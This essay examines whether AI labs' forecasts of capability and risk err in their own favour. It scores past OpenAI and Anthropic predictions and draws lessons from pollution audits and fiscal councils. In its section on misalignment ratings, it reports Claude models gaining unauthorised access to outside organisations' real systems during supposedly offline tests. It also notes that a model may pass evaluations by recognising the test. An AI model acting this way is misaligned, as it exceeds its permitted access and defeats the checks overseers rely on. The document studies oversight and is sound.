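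Researchers could measure the effect at labs by adapting Murrie's design. They could give lab employees identical test records with the model's name removed, and tell a randomly chosen half of the employees that the model was their own company's next release and the other half that it was a rival's. Each employee would privately estimate the chance that the model had crossed a threshold. A lower average for the company's "own" model would be direct evidence of bias, and comparing safety staff, product staff and executives would show which group was most biased.

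## Have labs' forecasts erred in the direction that suited them?

Nobody has published such an experiment on lab staff, but some of the labs' forecasts gave dates that have now passed. More of the errors helped the company than hurt it, though there are too few to establish a bias. Labs also predicted some things accurately, and OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries. Forecasters with no stake in the labs have often underestimated progress too.

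### What each audience rewards

Predicting fast progress helps a lab raise money and hire researchers, because investors pay more for a company if they expect its products to do much of the world's office work soon. But a lab that wants to release a model benefits from predicting that danger is distant, and the same executives may feel both pressures at around the same time.

A critic can call any forecasting error self-serving by saying that the lab was courting investors if it predicted progress too early, or calming regulators if it predicted progress too late. The fair way to check is to decide, before looking at the outcome, which error would have helped the company with the forecast's audience. A speech about the company's prospects is suspect if it predicted progress too early, and a risk rating is suspect if it understated the risk.

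Some of Anthropic's warnings cost it money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which listed safety steps that had hurt the company commercially, including strict biological filters. Calvin's own list included a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

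### Fast progress in public, low risk in safety documents

A prediction of fast progress and an assurance of low risk conflict only if they concern the same ability at the same time. In early 2025 Anthropic's statements about progress and risk were consistent. On 24 February it warned in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Ten days later it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027.

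In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described the company's systems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic. The same document argued that AI at around the current level should face minimal additional regulation. These positions are consistent, because the strict rules would apply to later systems, but OpenAI gave no test for deciding when minimal regulation should end.

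Anthropic's statements in early 2026 are harder to reconcile. At Davos in January, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. In February the company reported that none of its 16 surveyed employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 was likely to become able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Engineering and research are different jobs, and three months is shorter than a year. Still, suppose Amodei's remark meant a 60% chance within twelve months, spread evenly over the year:

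chance within three months = 1 − 0.4^(3/12) = about 20%

An employee who held the same view about researchers could honestly have chosen "unlikely" in the survey, because that was the lowest option and covered everything below 50%. But a 20% chance is too high for a company trying to show that its model is well short of a threshold. The public statement would have justified more caution than the survey result suggested.

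In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every seven. In August the company judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The June figures imply that progress on task length had become 1.75 times as fast (7 ÷ 4), which is less than a doubling, and they don't show how much of the increase came from AI. Anthropic also played down some of its more flattering numbers in June, warning that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity and that employees had probably overestimated how much the models helped them.

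OpenAI made a similar pair of claims in September 2026. It announced that it had built an automated "research intern", yet it had not rated any publicly released model as High for AI self-improvement. Its framework describes that level as equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both claims could be true, because an intern is more junior than that and the company may have been using stronger models internally than it had released.

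In most of these pairs, the exciting claim is about future models and the reassuring one is about current models. That is legitimate as long as the lab updates its safety ratings to match the future models when they arrive. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and again in November 2026, when it declared its automated-research threshold met.

### Capability forecasts that have come due

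OpenAI's best-documented success is a forecast for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, staff used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often it would solve short programming problems, and recorded the predictions before training finished. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI also pointed to a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI judged its own forecast and published it only with the result, but it had little reason to distort the numbers, since no particular score would have stopped the release.

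Amodei's forecast about code was bolder and less accurate. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. In October 2025 he said the 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic later reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code was "more than 80%" as of May 2026, eight months after the deadline. The two figures may use different measures, but if Claude's share had passed 90%, Anthropic would probably have said so. The forecast was clearly too early for code in general.

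Amodei's forecast was still right about the direction and scale of the change. Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of 20% by mid-2026 would have been much further off than his.

In October 2025, Altman announced an internal goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that OpenAI might "totally fail". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Whether that amounts to an intern depends on the definition, and OpenAI had published no test for outsiders to apply. Because the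 intern was a target, having it on time would also be better evidence of OpenAI's effort than of its ability to forecast.

OpenAI underestimated the pace of AI progress in another forecast. In November 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By August 2026 its Astra model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. It is unclear whether the error helped the company. A forecast of slower progress is unlikely to attract investors, but this one appeared in a document that argued for light regulation of current AI.

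Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI can't be scored yet, because its window runs into early 2027. In August the company judged that its models could not yet replace its research staff. If so, the models would fall well short of Nobel-level ability in most fields unless they improved quickly.

| Forecast | Outcome | Who judged it | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before GPT-4 finished training: scores on programming problems | Close for most groups | OpenAI | Slightly too high on the easiest |
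| Anthropic, February 2025: the next model may well need stronger safeguards | Anthropic applied them in May 2025 | Anthropic | None clear |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Amodei said it came true; Anthropic's later figure suggests otherwise | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code by March 2026 | Not reached in general | Anthropic's figure for its own code | Too fast |
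| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open | Nobody yet | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI | None, by its own account |
| OpenAI, November 2025: very small discoveries in 2026 | Ten long-standing mathematical problems solved by August | OpenAI announced the results | Too slow |

### The February verdict on biological and chemical risk

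In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models' help with biological and chemical weapons as very low. In August it raised its rating for the same period to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the company had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological misuse did not cover the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered them as a source of risk.

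The company then had a model search the roughly 133 million exchanges. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did no harm. But the February rating depended partly on how widely the safeguards applied, and they applied less widely than Anthropic thought, so the lack of harm doesn't show that the rating was correct.

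The error understated the risk, which suited Anthropic. Nothing suggests that its staff knew about the gap in February. More likely, they looked for risk where they expected to find it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction it could have withheld. It also concluded that other, similar problems were more likely to exist than it had thought, which is a reason to trust its other reassuring ratings a little less.

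A single upward revision is weak evidence of bias, because even a perfectly honest forecaster will sometimes have to make one. Suppose a lab puts a risk at 2% and knows there is a 10% chance that it will discover a gap that raises the figure to 6%. If it finds no gap, the estimate should fall slightly:

(2% − 0.10 × 6%) ÷ 0.90 = about 1.6%

An honest forecaster in this position would revise down a little nine times out of ten and up sharply the other time. A long series of only upward revisions would be suspicious, but Anthropic has published only two full risk reports.

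### The rating for misalignment

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned behaviour several times. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still very low in February 2026. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models, and in August it raised the rating to low. The August rating covered newer models, so the rise doesn't show that the earlier ratings were wrong.

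The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". It chose the higher rating because recent incidents, in which its models had behaved badly during cybersecurity tests, had made it less certain. Senior people at the company had argued for both positions. If the higher rating was a mistake, it went against the company's interest.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The February rating did not take this case into account, because Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.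 A much wider search, of 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious.

Mowshowitz thinks this is also a problem for the August rating. Part of Anthropic's argument is that monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, yet the company noticed the first three break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He still agrees with the rating of low because he thinks there is too much uncertainty for a lower one.

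In October, METR published its own assessment of this part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

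Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions. METR (2026) had reached a similar result about automated research in May, when it accepted the verdict but not the evidence for it.

An assurance based on a model's limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. METR (2025) relied partly on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities when it agreed with the pilot report. Anthropic says that in about a year its models went from completing tasks that take a person an hour and a half to completing tasks that take twelve hours. Unless safeguards improve enough to replace the assurance that limited capabilities provided, the same rating, reached by the same reasoning, will eventually be wrong.

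Verbal ratings also make errors hard to find. In August, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that a model had severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had detected, and "somewhat likely" that the company would contain any catastrophic harm from it. If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 55% and 75%, the chance that such misalignment exists and that Anthropic would fail to contain the harm is between 0.25% (1% × 25%) and 2.25% (5% × 45%). Two readers who accept both ratings could therefore differ ninefold in their estimates of the risk.

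The judgement about automated research is equally hard to score. METR doubted Anthropic's August conclusion, but it also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides were still significantly uncertain.

### How much can a few errors show?

The record contains three clear errors, counting Amodei's two predictions about code as one because he made them together. Two of the errors suited Anthropic, since Amodei predicted faster progress than occurred and the company's February verdict was too reassuring. OpenAI predicted slower progress on discoveries than occurred, which was against its interest if the forecast was meant for investors but in its interest if it was meant for regulators.

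If errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt a company, at least two out of three would help it half the time, and all three would help it one time in eight, so neither result would be surprising. With five errors, all five would have to favour the company for the probability to fall below one in twenty. The forecasts here are also the ones that attracted attention, and bold predictions that fail get more attention than dull ones that come true.

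### How have forecasters without a stake done?

Forecasters who don't share the labs' motive for error can still misjudge AI progress. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) about the coming years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts assigned 24.6%.

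*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute's study of biological risk, found a similar error in a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. Tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. OpenAI, which did have a stake, was more accurate when it warned in June 2025 that its upcoming models would reach its High threshold in biology.

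The outsiders put numbers on the danger, which the labs had not done. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Those numbers will take a long time to check. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one, so ten years without one would barely favour the lower figure.

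A smaller study covers the question Anthropic's threshold depends on. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* described a pilot with the same institute, in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress counted as tripling if effective compute grew as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

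A tripling is much harder to reach than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, as in the company's example, a doubling requires 81-fold growth in a year and a tripling requires 729-fold. Anthropic's November declaration therefore doesn't show that these forecasters were too cautious, and their question stays open until the end of 2028.

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates moved closer together when METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert then gave a 20.5% chance that progress would triple in speed, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. The groups disagreed far more about the chance of extreme events, such as worldwide energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. Before supposing any speed-up, superforecasters gave each of four such events a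 median chance below 0.5%, while experts gave each a median chance above 18%. Supposing that progress did triple in speed raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. There were so few participants that replacing one or two could have shifted these medians considerably, and METR called the results only suggestive.

Outsiders have also overestimated AI. Before METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers, economists predicted that AI tools would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The tools slowed the programmers down. The direction of outsiders' errors may therefore depend partly on what they are asked to predict. They have tended to underestimate how quickly models would pass tests, but in this trial they overestimated how much the models would help people in real work.

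Long-range forecasts have moved sharply as well. Sarma and colleagues note that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They also found that changing a question's framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. More broadly, they argue that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. Labs and independent forecasters have also rarely answered the same question at the same time, so nobody can yet separate the effect of a lab's stake from that of its better information.

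## How can a forecast be kept independent of the decision?

A lab knows its models better than outsiders do, so it can't just leave the forecasting to them. But it can change when its staff commit to a forecast, which staff make it, how they check it, who pays the outside checkers and who reads the results later. The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution audits in India, where a package of reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Independent budget forecasters have achieved less, and outside reviews of AI labs have often arrived after the release.

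### Registering forecasts before the results

Staff who write a forecast or a threshold after seeing the test results can fit it to them. Registration prevents this by requiring staff, before the final tests, to file the threshold, the tests, their predicted scores and the result that would stop the release. They can keep the document secret and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

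Some evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute in a 2015 study. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, leaving less for new treatments to improve.

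Registration fails if nobody compares the plan with the result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared them for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found unexplained discrepancies in 58. A lab could also file ten sealed forecasts and later open only the convenient one, so a registry has to number every filing and open them all. A lab that runs informal tests first can register as a prediction something it already knows, so the safest time to file is before training ends.

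Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair objection to fixing tests for models several years away, but a lab that plans to test a model in three months already knows most of the tests. It can amend the list as long as it logs each change before seeing the results. OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's programming scores before training finished, so at least some forecasts can meet this standard.

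### Keeping forecasters away from the launch date

People responsible for a launch date have something to lose from an unfavorable forecast. A lab can put its forecasters under a manager whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch, and not tell the forecasters the date until they have filed their estimates. The lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests that filing estimates first reduces bias.

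Separation can help even inside one company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of a credit rating agency in which two teams judged the same complex securities. The internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had useful warnings from its own staff before it changed the ratings.

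Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the scaling policy and can receive reports that the company has broken it. A stricter separation would divide these jobs among different people. Staff can instead report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and they can take complaints about the officer's conduct to a board member. These channels protect an employee who disagrees with a forecast, but they don't give that employee's estimate any weight in the decision.

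Managers can still control a separate forecasting team by choosing a compliant leader or by overruling the team without leaving a record. Forecasters can also learn the approximate launch date informally, for example from an invitation to the launch party.

### Checking good news as hard as bad news

Anthropic checked its February survey unevenly, questioning only the employees whose answers were unwelcome. A fairer rule sets the number of checks before anyone sees a result. For a survey, that could mean interviewing a random half of the respondents.

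For a test, even-handed checking can improve safety and hold back fewer safe models too. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a single test wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. If errors on separate runs are unrelated, the results are:

| Procedure | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models held back | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
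|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test once | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Rerun only the failures, once | 19% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Run it three times and take the majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

The weakness is the assumption about errors. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, it will probably pass all three runs, so some of the checks need a different method or team. A lab can also follow the rule for its official tests while informally investigating only the bad results.

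### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outsiders still have a conflict of interest if they depend on the company for work. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up outside audits of highly polluting plants. Auditors visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for false reports.

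But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half to leave the old system. Those plants faced four changes:

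- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

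The researchers also had the colleges re-measure emissions at some plants audited under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, their auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%.

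A clean report became much better evidence of a clean plant. According to the re-measurements, 55.7% of readings under the old system were truly within the limit, and about 61.5% under the new one. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, the share of clean reports that were false was:

- Old system: 28.8 ÷ (55.7 + 28.8) = 34%
- New system: 5.4 ÷ (61.5 + 5.4) = 8%

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of smoke readings as just within the limit, compared with 14% in the re-measurements.

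The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern arose because plants cleaned up where an honest report was most likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for emissions slightly above the limit, but it threatened or imposed them in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

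This result is relevant to the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic under its old policy. In Gujarat, the penalties stayed severe and the reports still became more honest, because the plants that faced the penalties no longer controlled the auditors' income. A lab that wants honest forecasts can therefore give up control over who makes them instead of weakening the consequences.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure what each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

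The comparison with AI is closest for capability evaluations, because a second team can repeat a test much as a college can measure smoke again, but nobody can re-measure the chance of a catastrophe. Two years may also be too short for auditors and re-checkers to learn to collude.

### Budget forecasts and fiscal councils

Many governments have their budget forecasts made or checked by fiscal councils, which are public bodies meant to be independent of party politics. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found in *Independent Fiscal Councils* that official forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments in European Union countries were, on average, less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP where a council existed.

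That difference is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers allowed for other differences between countries and years, the estimated reduction in optimism was about as large but could easily have been due to chance. The size of the errors, in either direction, fell by about 1% of GDP, which was borderline statistically significant. Councils had no clear effect on forecasts of economic growth, perhaps because governments have less room to bias those when many other forecasters publish their own. Countries also choose whether to create a council, so the more careful ones may have been the first to do so.

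The study also found that budget forecasts were more optimistic where budget rules were stricter. Governments may have used these forecasts to appear to comply, which is another sign that a binding threshold needs an independent forecaster.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, took over the official forecasts from the Treasury. The government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's. The paper behind that answer, *The OBR's forecast performance* (Atkins, 2023), adds that the pandemic made the OBR's average errors larger than the Treasury's had been.

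Independence did not remove every bias from the OBR's forecasts. According to a summary by MNI, a financial news service, the OBR has tended to be too pessimistic about the near future and too optimistic about later years, much like other British forecasters. *The Missing Link*, from the research institute NIESR, attributes the optimism largely to an assumption that productivity growth would return to its old average. Unlike an AI lab, the OBR had no product launch to protect, but it shared a mistaken assumption with other forecasters. Outside assessors of AI could make the same kind of mistake if they all rely on the tests that the labs use.

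The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) says that this helps it find persistent bias and act on it. *Chart of the week* (2026), from the accountants' body ICAEW, used the report to show how far borrowing in 2024–25 differed from a forecast made a few months before an election. This remedy is limited because forecasters can publish the same mistake for years before they correct it, as the productivity errors show.

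Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its forecasts were right. A lab can also defeat published checks by choosing which forecasts to grade or by keeping its forecasts vague.

Fiscal councils rarely have power over the budget. Calmfors and Wren-Lewis noted in *What should fiscal councils do?* (2011) that none then had formal control over fiscal decisions. Economists writing for VoxEU list four features that distinguish a useful council from a smokescreen: a broad mandate, the ability to publish, independence from politics, and direct contact with the people who set the budget. A government might, for example, have to explain why its forecast differs from the council's. A lab could accept the same duty without giving an outsider the final decision.

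### Outside review of Anthropic's claims

METR's review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how slow a careful review can be.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes the risk report |
| 6 March | METR officially begins its review |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a list of disagreements |
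| 14 April | METR sends a draft |
| 27 April | METR sends two versions of the finished review |
| 8 May | METR publishes both |

The review appeared about three months after the release. By then, selected companies were using Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

METR had good access. A small METR team received a confidential supplement with details of the staff survey, an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team also drew on material from METR's earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (2026), including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

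METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could disclose any removals. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It used neither power, but a reviewer that knows about a veto may soften its criticism, and the public would never see a blocked review. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies under agreements that gave them no right to approve the published report. Yet Anthropic still held a veto over METR's review in October.

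Anthropic's current policy sets better terms for a formal outside review. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how the company treated them. They see the full report except what the company must legally withhold, and they judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

The rules on conflicts of interest are also fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic should avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on work for AI companies like itself. It selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Unlike the regulator's partners in Gujarat, Anthropic doesn't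 draw reviewers at random or have a second group re-check their work.

The policy requires such a review only when a risk report both has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the trust asks for one. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not ask for a review of the August report. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, so it is unclear whether a report on its current models would need a review.

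The timing is a bigger weakness. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but even then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would already have decided.

### What a late review can still do

A review after a model's release can correct the public record, as METR expected its comments on the survey to do, and can improve the next assessment. In 2025 the review process also led to several revisions of both Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review of it (2025). If a late review finds a serious danger, a lab can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded.

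Forecasters can also be more careful when they expect a later check. The re-measurements that followed the audits in Gujarat probably worked partly because auditors expected them and could lose money or their certificates. A lab's forecasters have less reason to fear a critical review if it has no consequences for the lab.

A review done after a release can't show what the reviewer would have concluded before it. METR wrote that without the evidence that emerged after the release, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the problems "critical" if the answers had not satisfied it. METR calls a problem critical when it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. An early review might therefore have delayed a model that turned out to be safe enough, or made Anthropic produce better evidence before releasing it.

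### Who could stop a release?

Current proposals differ mainly in who judges the evidence and what happens if that judge is not convinced.

| Proposal or law | Who judges the evidence | Could the judge stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company, which must disclose its reasoning | Only the company itself |
| Regular outside assessment, as METR proposes | Independent assessors | No |
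| Board approval, as GovAI suggests | The company's board | Yes |
| Outside governance, as Anthropic recommends for the industry | Third parties | Possibly, if a law gave them the power |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The company and outside auditors, with the courts as a backstop | A court could |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. Companies disclose information and public bodies verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach suits a field that changes quickly, but it produces evidence about a dangerous release more reliably than it prevents one. The report says that California needs stronger outside evaluation.

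GovAI suggests requiring a company's board to approve any model above a certain capability level. This would take little effort and put a second group of people between the forecast and the launch, though directors also have duties to the company. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry, which would have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments arrange this, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies do it voluntarily. OpenAI's November proposal for shared safety checks has a similar aim.

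SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's attorney general could have sued to enforce this.

An outside reviewer with the power to stop a release would tend to refuse too often, because people would blame it for a disaster it allowed but would seldom notice a useful model it had blocked. Giving the reviewer only a limited right to delay reduces this problem. If it could hold a release for two weeks, and the lab's board could overrule it only by publishing the board's reasons, a mistaken objection would do little harm and the lab would find it hard to ignore a sound one. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, two weeks may not be enough, and a public authority would need the power to extend the delay.

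### What independence costs

METR's review took nine weeks from its official start to publication. A lab that releases a major model every ten weeks would slow down considerably if it waited that long each time. Bowman and colleagues published Anthropic's pilot report before settling their disagreements with reviewers because they thought the issue was too timely to wait. Reviewers can save time by starting while the model is still in training, though the version they assess may later change.

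Secrecy is harder to avoid because outside reviewers need details of models and safeguards that would help rivals or attackers. They therefore sign confidentiality agreements, and the public must trust their summary. It helps if reviewers can say how important the withheld evidence is, as Anthropic's policy allows.

Few people can do this work. METR did not investigate whether AI research gives early warning of dangerous biology or cyberattacks, because it lacked expertise in those fields. Strict rules on personal ties exclude some qualified people, and the labs hire others. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. GovAI argues that Anthropic could help by committing to work with new review organisations, which would give them a reason to form. But if a few labs were their only customers, the reviewers would face the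 same pressure as Gujarat's auditors, although a shared fund would reduce that pressure.

Forecasters who know they will be graded may hedge. If one model in ten crosses a threshold, a forecaster who says "10%" every time will be right on average but won't help anyone decide which model to stop. Others will give wide ranges or use words instead of numbers. Requiring a number for each model and keeping forecasters' names private both help. A scoring rule can also reward forecasters for telling dangerous models from safe ones.

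### A protocol for one release

Suppose a lab is training a model that may help novices make biological weapons, and its safety case depends on filters. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Register the question.** Six weeks before training ends, the lab's forecasters file their tests, predicted scores and stopping rule with an outside registry. They choose a question that someone can answer later: how likely is it that outside testers will find a reliable way past the filters within 90 days of release? An estimate above 20% stops the release.

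2. **Leave the date open.** Until the lab has applied the stopping rule, its managers promise customers no launch date and sign no contract that depends on one.

3. **Draw the reviewers by lot.** The registry picks a team from a list of qualified groups with no financial ties to the lab. It pays them a flat fee from a fund to which all the large labs contribute.

4. **Test on a fixed schedule.** The lab runs every test three times, whatever the first result. The reviewers repeat a random fifth of the tests, passes included, and add one that the lab has never seen.

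5. **Estimate separately.** Five lab forecasters and three reviewers each file a probability before discussing it. The registry takes the median of each group, so no manager can pick a favourite. The lab's median is 12% and the reviewers' is 30%.

6. **Apply the stopping rule.** Because one median is above 20%, the lab holds the model back for two weeks. The reviewers explain that the filters don't cover a platform used by contractors, and the lab fixes the gap. Both groups estimate once more, giving 8% and 15%. If the reviewers had stayed above 20%, the board could have gone ahead only by overruling them in a published statement, and a regulator could have extended the delay.

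7. **Decide and publish.** The chief executive can still refuse. If the lab goes ahead, it sets a date and publishes the stopping rule, both rounds of estimates and any changes to the tests. The reviewers state whether the redactions hide anything important.

8. **Check the forecast after 90 days.** Suppose testers get past the filters on day 40. The lab restricts the model until it has repaired them, and the registry records the outcome beside both forecasts. One failure doesn't discredit an estimate of 15%, because such events should happen about once in seven releases. Over 20 releases with the same estimate, the registry would expect about three failures. If it counted ten, the forecasters would have been far too confident, and the next lab to rely on them would know it.

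## Can forecasters be rewarded for accuracy when their forecast decides what happens?

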